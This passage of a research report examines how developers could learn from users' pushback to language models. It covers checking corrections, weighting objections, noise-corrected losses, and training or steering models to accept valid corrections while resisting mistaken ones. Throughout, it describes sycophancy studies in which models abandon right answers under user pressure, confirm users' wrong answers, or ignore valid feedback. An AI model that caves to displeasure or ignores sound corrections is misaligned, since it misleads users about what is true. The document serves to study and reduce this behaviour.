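How a developer can check a correction depends on the subject. For code, the developer can run tests, which are convincing if they cover the disputed behaviour. A search can settle a factual question such as the capital of Australia, but Tran's experiments showed that a relevant passage that doesn't contain the answer can make a model abandon a correct answer. A reference answer is the most reliable check, but it exists only for questions that somebody has already answered, where the user's pushback adds little.

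People can also do some of the checking. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators verify preference labels with the help of external tools and strong language models, and those labels then guide language models that label more data. The project didn't work with follow-up messages, but a developer could apply the same method to pushback by having people carefully verify a small set of objections, then using that set to guide and test an automatic checker.

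Kongsilp provides evidence that an independent check can matter a great deal, although the errors in that study were failed attempts that a judge had accepted, not right answers that users had disputed. Some of the nightly training took place in a simulated online shop. When the shop's own score for the purchase was used to judge attempts, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's comments, its score averaged 23 on day 14. At the end of a year-long version, the self-judging models averaged 5, while the single model trained on true outcomes scored 61. The self-judging models also trained on second attempts, which the others didn't have, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

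A few bad examples did a lot of damage. In 20 runs, a separate model read the users' reactions and decided which attempts to keep. Seven of these runs included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of the seven ended with a score of 3 or less. A developer with a large log would have more good examples to dilute the bad ones, but a system that starts learning from a handful of messages could have the same problem.

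Checking can distort the data even when every check is correct. Kongsilp ran a second experiment on customer-service tasks, again using true outcomes to judge success. About three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, because the small models succeeded most often there. The larger of the two models improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it never practised. The experiment had only three runs, so the result is suggestive at best. A developer who trained only on verifiable objections might have a similar problem, since most of those objections would probably concern code and mathematics.

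### Why a second model may miss the same error

When no test or reference answer exists, another language model is the obvious checker. If it confirmed 70% of valid objections and 5% of mistaken ones, it would confirm about 5.6 of the 8 valid objections in the illustration and 2.5 of the 49 mistaken ones. About 70% of the confirmed objections would then be valid, compared with 14% of all the objections.

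The 70% detection rate may be too optimistic, because language models are trained on much of the same text and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the first model answered "Sydney" because many web pages imply it, a second model may accept "Sydney" for the same reason. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the related problem described earlier, that a model judges repairs less accurately when it couldn't have made them without feedback. If the checker confirmed only 30% of valid objections, about half of the objections it confirmed would be mistaken.

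Users are most valuable for catching errors when they know something the first model doesn't. A checker has the most trouble with these errors because it may lack the same knowledge, so it may reject a valid objection.

The checker might also give in to the user. Many of the models in the caving tests abandoned right answers when a user named a wrong one, and a model that reads "No, it's Sydney" while checking the answer could do the same. One precaution is to ask the checker which of the two cities is the capital, in random order, without revealing which one the user preferred. This removes the social pressure but keeps the alternative answer, which is the useful part of the objection. This precaution won't help if the model believes the wrong answer.

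### Which objections to trust more

A developer who can't check every objection can give more weight to the kinds that tend to be valid. An error message is stronger evidence than "Are you sure?" if users often send error messages after wrong answers and rarely after right ones. The table divides the objections from the earlier illustration into three kinds, with invented rates that add up to the same totals (*h* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05).

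| Objection | Share of wrong answers that draw it | Share of right answers that draw it | P(wrong), 90% accurate model | P(wrong), 98% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an error message or failed test | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Names another answer | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Bare challenge | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Treating all objections to the 90% accurate model alike would give each one the average 0.47 probability that the answer was wrong, which is too low for error messages and too high for bare challenges. For the 98% accurate model, even an error message usually comes from something other than a wrong answer, so it is a reason to inspect the answer but not to train against it.

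To use such weights, a developer would have to measure the rates on a sample of checked answers. Nobody seems to have published these rates for real conversations. An objection that gives a reason or names an alternative can still be mistaken, as when a user says "1900 divides by four" to argue that 1900 was a leap year, or "No, it's Sydney" about the capital of Australia.

Some detailed objections are easy to check because the evidence is already in the conversation. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) sorts shoppers' replies into several categories, including explicit criticism and pure negative feedback. In explicit criticism, the user points out that the agent violated a requirement they had already stated. In pure negative feedback, the user rejects a recommendation without saying how to improve it. If a shopper complains that they asked for size 9, the developer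 can check the earlier messages, but a reply like "I don't like these" contains no claim to check against them.

When the user doesn't reply again, the shopping system also records whether they eventually bought something. A purchase is useful evidence because people don't buy things just to be polite. Kongsilp suggests also learning from returns, edits and cancellations, which can reveal problems the user couldn't see during the conversation. But actions are ambiguous too. A shopper may leave because the shoes were too expensive, even though the agent described them accurately.

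Giving more weight to detailed objections discounts valid ones from the many users who can't explain what is wrong. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents, said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Participants also described giving up on feedback once the AI had got basic things wrong more than twice. A developer who kept only well-argued corrections would lose valid ones from these users and learn mainly from people who are good at writing them.

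Kongsilp's results show that a strict filter can discard valid feedback along with misleading feedback. The first version of the reader tested on realistic simulated users mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success. The next version first decided whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, which cut this figure to 1.0%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it stayed close to the model trained on true outcomes, but they learned from only about two examples a day. By day 60, their scores had fallen from between 53 and 60 to between 9 and 22, although few of the examples they learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and suggests giving a model equally few verified examples to test whether scarcity was the cause.

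### Combining several users

If many users receive the same answer, the developer can also count how many object. Suppose the rates are again *h* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, and the model is 98% accurate. The chance that the answer was wrong is 14% after one objection from one user, 30% if 3 out of 10 users object, and 84% if 4 out of 10 do.

This calculation assumes that users make mistakes independently, but in the Canberra example they share a misconception. If four of 10 users objected to "Canberra", the developer would calculate an 84% probability that it was wrong. With the correct objection rates for that question (30% for the right answer and 5% for the wrong one), the probability would be about 1 in 10,000.

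A developer can also try to learn which users are reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to do this without knowing the right labels in advance. For pushback, it amounts to estimating a separate hit rate *h_j* and false-alarm rate *f_j* for each user *j*:

1. Start with a guess at *p_i*, the probability that answer *i* is wrong. The share of users who objected to it will do.
2. Estimate each user's rates from these guesses. If *o_ij* is 1 when user *j* objected to answer *i* and 0 otherwise, then *h_j* = Σ *p_i* *o_ij* / Σ *p_i* and *f_j* = Σ (1 − *p_i*) *o_ij* / Σ (1 − *p_i*), where the sums cover all the answers that user saw. Estimate the overall share of wrong answers by averaging the *p_i*.
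3. Recalculate each *p_i* with Bayes' rule, using the new rates of the users who saw that answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that three users have the following estimated rates.

| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Cem | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose Ben and Cem object to an answer and Ana does not. The probability of this pattern with a wrong answer is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.0024. With a right answer, it is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0132. The probability that the answer is wrong is therefore 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.0132), or about 15%. If only Ana had objected, it would be 74%. A majority vote would label the answer wrong in the first case and right in the second, although the probabilities favor the opposite label each time. Cem's objections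 don't change the probability, because he objects to right and wrong answers equally often.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with three, five or seven votes per product. The method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote. Its advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern similar to users overlooking errors more often than they dispute right answers. But in these tests the votes were independent, and each annotator had a fixed accuracy.

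Chat logs fit these assumptions poorly. An answer usually goes to one user, who reacts once or not at all, so there is nothing to compare the reaction with. The developer could group conversations with the same question and answer, but this works only for common questions. Most users also see too few errors for the developer to estimate their individual hit rates. Someone who has received 100 answers from a 98% accurate model has seen about two wrong ones. Estimating rates for groups, such as all users who paste in error messages, would be more practical.

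A shared misconception can also lead the method to give the wrong users more weight. If many users object to "Canberra" and few object to "Sydney", the first step rates "Canberra" as the more doubtful answer. The second step then raises the estimated hit rates of the users who objected to it, and later rounds can reinforce the mistake. A set of independently verified answers would reduce this risk. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses human labels in this way to set the starting estimates for combining labels from two language models. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the Dawid–Skene method to users' reactions in chats.

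Other research has removed unreliable raters altogether. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But consistency is a poor guide to accuracy in factual disputes, because someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time.

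### Correcting the loss for known error rates

The last approach changes the training to compensate for false labels. The model learns to predict whether an answer is wrong, and the developer could then use it as part of a reward model. During training, a loss function penalises bad predictions. Let *L*_wrong be the loss if the correct label is "wrong" and *L*_right the loss if it is "right".

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to replace these losses so that false labels cancel out on average. For pushback, the developer needs a corrected loss *A* for answers that drew an objection and another, *B*, for answers that didn't. The average corrected loss should equal the true loss both for wrong answers and for right ones:

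*hA* + (1 − *h*)*B* = *L*_wrong

*fA* + (1 − *f*)*B* = *L*_right.

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − *f*) and the second by (1 − *h*), then subtracting, eliminates *B*. The factor in front of *A* becomes *h*(1 − *f*) − *f*(1 − *h*), which simplifies to *h* − *f*. This gives

*A* = [(1 − *f*)*L*_wrong − (1 − *h*)*L*_right] / (*h* − *f*),

and the same steps for *B* give

*B* = [*hL*_right − *fL*_wrong] / (*h* − *f*).

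With *h* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, the denominator is 0.35. The corrected loss is 2.71 *L*_wrong − 1.71 *L*_right for an answer that drew pushback, and 1.14 *L*_right − 0.14 *L*_wrong for one that didn't. The negative terms offset the false labels. When an answer is right, the small negative *L*_wrong terms from users who didn't object cancel, on average, the occasional large positive one from a mistaken objection.

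If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, *h* − *f* is zero and the correction is impossible, because pushback contains no information about correctness. If the difference is small, the correction is still right on average, but individual examples have large and opposite effects. With Huang's rates for assistants that disagreed with the user (23.8% and 19.3%), for example, the corrected loss for a challenged answer is 17.9 *L*_wrong − 16.9 *L*_right. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound in which the main term that depends on the amount of data is inversely proportional to *h* − *f*. For the simple linear models they analyse, keeping that term the same when the difference falls from 0.35 to 0.045 would take about 60 times as many examples.

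The formula also requires a bounded loss, but the usual logarithmic loss can grow without limit. A flexible model could become extremely confident that every challenged answer is wrong, which would make *L*_right enormous and drive the corrected loss towards minus infinity. To prevent this, a developer would have to cap the loss or limit the model's confidence.

Natarajan and colleagues offer a simpler alternative that changes the threshold for calling an answer wrong. The developer can train a model on the uncorrected labels to predict pushback, then classify an answer as wrong if the predicted probability is above (*h* + *f*) / 2, or 22.5% in the illustration. An answer with that probability of pushback is equally likely to be right or wrong. The usual threshold of 50% would miss nearly every error, since users object to only 40% of wrong answers.

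In experiments on synthetic data, their methods achieved over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels corrupted. However, the researchers flipped those labels at random, at rates they chose. The results are good evidence that the mathematics works, but they don't show how well the methods would work on user pushback.

A developer would have to estimate the rates first. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the practical bottleneck of such methods and proposes a loss that doesn't need the rates. The rates are hard to estimate from checked answers when the model is accurate. In a random sample of 1,000 answers from a 98% accurate model, about 20 are wrong, so an estimated hit rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The difference *h* − *f* could then be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.56. Natarajan and colleagues tune the rates by comparing the results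 of several values on held-out data, but for pushback a developer would still want some verified labels for that comparison.

### Why shared misconceptions break the correction

The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of drawing an objection and that every right answer does too. Its effect on a particular answer shows why this matters. If a share *q* of users object to the answer, its average corrected loss is

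[(*q* − *f*)*L*_wrong + (*h* − *q*)*L*_right] / (*h* − *f*).

The weight on "wrong" is therefore (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*). It is 1 when users object to an answer as often as they usually object to wrong answers, and 0 when they object as often as they usually do to right ones. For the question about Australia's capital, the formula gives the opposite of the correct weight.

| Answer | Share of users who object | Weight on "wrong" | Weight on "right" |
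|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 30% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Sydney | 5% | 0 | 1 |

Without the correction, the two answers would differ by only 25 percentage points, the gap between their objection rates. Dividing by *h* − *f* increases the difference to 71 points, so the model learns the misconception more strongly. The threshold method fails in the same way, because the 30% objection rate is above the 22.5% threshold and the 5% rate is below it.

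One remedy is to let the error rates differ between examples, a more general form of loss correction that *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes. With *h* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.30 for the question about the capital, the formula correctly gives "Canberra" a weight of 0 on "wrong" and "Sydney" a weight of 1. Objections become informative here once the developer knows that users object more often to the correct answer than to the wrong one. But to know that, the developer would need to have checked which city is the capital, and could then label both answers without consulting users.

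## Can a model be trained to accept valid corrections and reject mistaken ones?

Cleaner labels help developers learn more accurately from pushback, but the model still has to respond when a user objects. If it has correctly said that Australia's capital is Canberra and the user replies "No, it's Sydney", it should keep its answer and explain why. If it has said "Sydney" and the user replies "No, it's Canberra", it should change its answer. The two objections have the same form and tone, so a model can't handle both correctly just by changing its answers more or less often.

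### What the model should do

A sensible standard is that a model should change its answer when the user gives a good reason or when a second check finds an error, but not because the user is displeased. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations, counts yielding to pressure without new evidence as a failure and correcting a wrong answer after a valid challenge as a success. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out sycophancy, but that rule alone doesn't require a model to accept valid corrections, since a model that never changed its answer would comply with it.

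Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish evidence from pressure. A user who explains how a drug behaves in the body supplies evidence, while one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure. They call a model pressure-independent if pressure does not change its response probabilities.

That definition is too strict for bare challenges such as "Are you sure?", which also count as pressure under it. Lee found that a model with room to reason can correct many errors after that question, and strict independence would rule out those corrections. An objection is itself weak evidence of an error if users dispute wrong answers more often than right ones. A model should therefore recheck its answer after a bare challenge and change it only if the check shows it was wrong.

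### Why training in one direction fails

Early remedies focused on teaching models to resist users' opinions. According to Tran's summary, Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that models would agree with clearly false arithmetic claims, and that fine-tuning on simple synthetic data reduced this. Chen, Feng and colleagues reuse Wei's data in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They describe it as synthetic claims about language tasks, such as whether two questions are duplicates, each paired with a user's opinion. The model should give the objectively correct answer whatever the user thinks. This is useful for teaching it to disregard unsupported opinions, but it doesn't teach it to use a correction.

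*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes a similar approach. Each training pair consists of a plain question and a version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer, and the model learns to answer the second as it answered the first. The paper's sycophancy test counts how often the model picks the user's suggestion, and its capability test uses questions without suggestions. Neither test measures whether the model can still benefit from a user who is right.

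The trouble with one-sided training is easy to see in a formula. Let *m* be the share of objections in the training data that are mistaken, *k* the model's cave rate and *c* its correction rate. If the model earns one point whenever its final answer is right, its average score is

*m*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *m*)*c*.

If every objection is mistaken, *m* is 1 and the score doesn't depend on *c*, so a model that never changes its answer gets full marks. If every objection is valid, the score doesn't depend on *k*, and a model that always gives in gets full marks. With equal numbers of each, the score is (1 + *c* − *k*) / 2. Always giving in and never giving in then both score one half, and a model can do better only by accepting valid corrections more often than mistaken ones.

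*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always gives the correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learns to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones, as Azarbal and colleagues had found in an earlier study.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested resistance training more directly. They asked four small open models questions, then either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is … Are you sure?") or supplied a note with evidence for the right one. They used DPO to train the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking data set, this training cut Llama-3.1-8B's cave rate by 32.9 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending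 on the apparent source of the evidence.

Before training, the model caved on about 91% of its right answers and corrected about 80% of its wrong ones when given a reference note. Subtracting the changes from these rates suggests that after training it would still cave more than half the time and would correct only about a quarter of its errors. This estimate is rough because the starting rates come from a different portion of the data. On a set of mathematics questions, training the same model to accept evidence raised its correction rate by 15.0 points but also raised its cave rate by 11.7.

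### Training on both kinds of correction

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), a study of debates between language models, introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT). This method became the starting point for balanced training. It generates disagreements about trivia questions with known answers, so it doesn't depend on noisy labels from users.

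1. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer a question separately, so that they have a chance to disagree.
2. They then discuss it for up to four turns in total. A model trying to persuade uses logic, emotion or claims of credibility, while its listener has instructions to be either receptive or resistant.
3. At each turn, the speaker writes a response for each of its instructions. The discussion therefore branches into a tree, and a branch ends when the models agree.
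4. Each response gets a score, and the higher-scoring of two alternative responses becomes the preferred one in a training pair.
5. The researchers discard pairs whose answers don't really differ, then remove some examples of resistance, which are more common, until the two kinds are balanced.

The score of a response *y* is

*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y*′),

where correct(*y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the responses that follow directly from *y*. Suppose one model says "Sydney". If the other replies "No, it's Canberra" and two right answers follow, the reply scores 3. If it replies "You're right, it's Sydney", the discussion ends and the reply scores 0. A reply that says only "I disagree" scores 2 if it leads to the same two right answers, so training can favour a useful objection even before anyone has named the right answer.

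The model being trained first learns to imitate the preferred responses. DPO then widens the gap between the probabilities it assigns to preferred and rejected responses. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared this with training on only one kind of example. In half of their test dialogues, the other speaker disputed a right answer, and in the other half, the other speaker corrected a wrong one.

| Model and training | Right after a mistaken correction | Right after a valid correction | Average |
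|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
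| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model that always kept the existing answer would average 50%, as would one that always adopted the suggestion. The original small models scored below 50%, and only balanced training raised them above it. However, Mistral accepted slightly fewer valid corrections after balanced training than before. Accept-only training was meant to increase the acceptance of valid corrections, but it did so only in the 70-billion-parameter model.

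The resist-only figures for that model may make resistance training look worse than it has to be, because some of the model's training runs produced a version that refused to answer questions in a separate "Are you sure?" test. But the small models show the expected pattern, with a large gain in resistance and an even larger loss in receptiveness.

A test with only false claims would have favoured resist-only training, the wrong method. On such a test, the 70-billion-parameter model adopted misinformation 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. In the "Are you sure?" test, balanced training eliminated a 33-point drop in accuracy. The trained model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. However, a net change near zero can't show whether the model corrected any errors or just stopped changing its answers.

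The equal mix of valid and mistaken corrections may not suit real conversations. If three quarters of the objections an assistant receives are mistaken, a model trained on that mix may give in too readily. A developer could adjust the mix using a sample of objections that have been checked for validity, but the right proportions would depend on the model's accuracy and the subject.

### Later versions of balanced training

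In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to longer arguments and safety questions. They tried to persuade nine models over three turns, arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right. On professional and academic questions, the older models in the table accepted many suggestions, both right and wrong.

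| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted false suggestions almost as often as true ones, so it would score very well on a test that measured only receptiveness to correction. Tan and colleagues used DPO to train it on pairs of responses drawn from its own conversations. Some pairs trained it to prefer responses written by GPT-4o-mini, which refuted misleading arguments and affirmed valid ones, over its original responses. Other pairs trained it to give the correct answer afterwards.

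This training raised Llama's accuracy under misleading persuasion on safety questions from 4.2% to 76.5%. Tan and colleagues report that, unlike training only on refutations, it also improved receptiveness to valid corrections. But each safety question has one safe answer, so a model can tell valid corrections from mistaken ones by recognising which option is safe. A model that doesn't know Australia's capital has no similar way to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney".

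Ma and colleagues got less encouraging results from balanced training. They trained four models to both resist pressure and accept evidence, and tested each on four data sets. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and data set, the training failed to improve both abilities. Three of those failures involved Qwen3-8B, which had less to gain because it started with a low cave rate and a high correction rate.

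Even their successes don't show that a model has learned to evaluate evidence. The evidence in their test always supports the right answer, and the pressure is an unsupported suggestion. A model could therefore do well by accepting every message that looks like a reference note, but it would then also accept a false note that Sydney is Australia's capital. A harder test would include misleading notes and unsupported suggestions that happen to be right. The method of Tan and colleagues comes closer to this, because its valid and misleading arguments use the same six styles of persuasion.

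### Rewarding a correct final answer

Reinforcement learning lets a model try its own responses to an objection and rewards the good ones. The most direct approach is to reward a correct final answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) does this, and adds a smaller reward for each reasoning step that brings the model closer to the answer. The smaller reward could help a model recheck its work by giving it some guidance before it finishes.

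The paper targets two kinds of sycophancy in which the user is wrong: abandoning a correct belief when challenged, and adopting a user's error despite knowing better. The correctness reward would work just as well for training a model to accept valid corrections, but only if the training conversations include some.

Mohsin and colleagues instead reward a model for ignoring pressure while following evidence. For each question, they write two contexts that support opposite positions. The simulated user always asserts the position the first context supports, claiming one of three levels of authority. In the hardest case, the model is given the second context and has to follow its evidence against the user's assertion.

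The reward compares each response with the one the model gave to the same context without pressure. It rises when the two agree and falls when they contradict each other, with penalties for hedging and for agreeing with the user's asserted position. Because the comparison response changes with the context, a model can't maximise the reward by giving the same answer every time.

Gemma-2 was one of five models trained this way. After training, its responses to factual questions varied less between low and high pressure (a score of 0.024, down from 0.037) and differed more between opposing contexts (0.422, up from 0.331). A model can evidently become more resistant to pressure and more responsive to evidence at the same time. The training also reduced how often models adopted users' suggested answers, by up to 17 points, in the evaluation from Sharma and colleagues, which used forms of pressure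 absent from the training data.

However, the reward measures consistency more than truth. A model that was wrong without pressure earns a high score by staying wrong under pressure. The formula has an extra term for factual correctness in mathematics and physics, but that term also compares the response with the one the model gave without pressure. In mathematics, at most one of two opposing positions can be right, yet the reward encourages the model to follow whichever one the context supports. To train the model to question bad evidence, a developer would need verified answers.

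A reward can also depend on how specific the feedback is. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) trains a language model to imitate a student with a misconception. The training rewards the model for reaching the right answer after feedback aimed at that misconception, and penalizes it for doing so after generic or misdirected feedback. This makes sense for a simulated student, but an assistant should get credit for finding its error even if the user said only "Are you sure?", because the user needs the right answer.

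### Steering the model from the inside

Another approach, activation steering, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. A researcher compares the activations behind two kinds of behaviour, such as agreeing and disagreeing, and adds the difference to the model's activations during a conversation. This can make one kind of behaviour more common.

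Lee derived a direction from the difference between cases in which a model kept its right answer and cases in which it caved. In Qwen3-4B, the direction had its strongest effect at one layer about halfway through the network, where it cut the cave rate from 6.1% to zero but also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. Removing the part of the direction that also affected wrong answers didn't help, and weaker and stronger versions showed the same tradeoff between caving and correction.

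The result applies to a model that had to answer without reasoning. Lee tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on wrong answers only, to separate those the model corrected from those it kept. When replies were cut short, the probe also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the model could reason at length, the probe did not usefully improve predictions based on the model's own confidence. So a single tendency to change answers may explain both correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones, but only when the model can't reason at length.

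Ma and colleagues believe caving and evidence-based correction are more closely connected, because they found substantial overlap between the components that drive each. They also found that the steering directions for the two behaviours were similar. This similarity may not mean much, because Lee measured a similarity of 0.785 between two such directions, then found values between 0.6 and 0.9 after shuffling the labels, and withdrew the measurement. The overlap between components is separate evidence and doesn't have this particular problem. When Ma and colleagues removed the shared part of the two directions before steering, the improvement was modest and varied between models.

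Steering a model towards disagreement can reduce its agreement with contradictory positions much more than its agreement with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B whether it agreed with opposite positions on the same topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics it usually agreed with both. Before steering, its agreement was above 90% both on these topics and with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering reduced agreement by 88.9% on the seven topics and by 14.3% on the factual statements.

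This is fairly selective, though most of the topics on which the model agreed with everyone were matters of taste. The model already rejected clearly false claims more than 94% of the time, so the experiment couldn't show much improvement there. It also tested opinions in a user's first message, not objections to an answer. Buchan could distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the model's activations, but the steering direction affected both, so researchers may be able to detect a distinction without being able to use it to control the model.

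Chen and colleagues developed a more predictable control. They compared activations on the sycophantic and honest versions of 200 prompt pairs to find the main differences. A single setting then scales the activations more strongly along those differences than elsewhere. Across three models and three data sets, turning the setting up generally made honest answers more common, and turning it down made sycophantic ones more common. The average change was 15.4 percentage points in each direction, compared with 8.7 for four other methods.

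They wanted to be able to both increase and reduce agreement because a model that suppresses agreement too much may reject valid opinions. But adjusting how much a model agrees overall doesn't by itself make it agree at the right times. They measured how often a model gives its original answer and how often it adopts the user's suggestion, but not how often it accepts a valid correction.

A gate could turn steering on only when it would help. To build one, Lee trained classifiers to predict whether the model's first answer was right, then steered the model to keep answers predicted to be right and, in some versions, to change the others. The best gate improved accuracy by 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 6.9 and 1.5 points for a gate given the correct answers.

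The classifiers were reasonably good, ranking a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. But a gate with that level of performance might typically flag 70% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones. If the model's answers were right 66% of the time, about two in five of the flagged answers would be right, and steering the model to change them would do harm.

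### When models resist correct feedback

Models can also resist valid corrections without any special training. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at a problem. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained what had gone wrong without revealing the final answer. The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best remained 15 to 25 points short of it on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems) and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA (difficult science questions).

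Poor feedback caused only some of these failures. Another language model reviewed the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had not solved and attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

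"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, because a model can accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to do the mathematics. In one task, models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar rules, and none exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, which looks at least partly like a lack of skill. The repeated multiple-choice answers are better evidence that models sometimes fail to act on information they could easily use.

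To stop models from repeating earlier answers, Jiang and colleagues generated 25 new answers, discarded any the model had already tried, and picked one of the rest. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the target. The model's initial confidence didn't predict which errors would persist, and neither did the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. The models are now old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems.

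Models may also discount valid evidence when it is presented as a user's opinion. Ma and colleagues gave models the same evidence either as a reference note or as something the user thought. On average, all four models corrected fewer errors with the user's version, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Since the evidence was the same, the models missed valid corrections because of how the user introduced them. Some caution towards users is still reasonable because they can misquote a source.

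### How well a model can judge its own answer

When an objection contains no new information, a model has to judge it using what it already knows. In the original study of balanced training, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when a balanced model would switch to another speaker's answer. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Whether the new answer was correct had no significant additional effect.

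The training had therefore taught the model to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. This works when the more plausible answer is correct, as it often is in trivia. But a model that rates "Sydney" as a more plausible capital of Australia than "Canberra" will reject a valid correction to "Canberra" and accept a mistaken one to "Sydney".

A perfectly rational model would also take into account how users behave. The odds that the user's answer is right, compared with the model's own, are

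[P(user's answer) / P(model's answer)] × [rate of this objection if the user is right / rate if the model is right].

In the earlier illustration, users named another answer after 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, a ratio of 10. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.08 to "Sydney", and the user objects that the answer is Sydney. The odds in favour of "Sydney" are then 0.89 to 1, so the model should narrowly keep its answer. If it had started with 0.70 and 0.25, the odds would be 3.6 to 1, and it should switch. The second calculation leads to the wrong capital even though the general rates are sensible, because people object to the right answer unusually often on this question.

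New evidence can overcome this limit. A failed test gives a model something to check that wasn't in its original answer, and a quotation from a reliable source can supply a fact it never learned. This may be why feedback helped the weaker model most in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

Evidence doesn't always correct misconceptions, however. Before any training, the four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected 59% to 68% of their errors about obscure people and things when given a relevant passage. On TruthfulQA's questions about common falsehoods, they corrected only 7% to 17%. The TruthfulQA passages may have been less useful, because the researchers had to extract them from whole Wikipedia pages. But if the models were also less likely to correct an error because it was a common falsehood, users with a correct source would have the most trouble correcting a model on questions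 that many other users also get wrong.
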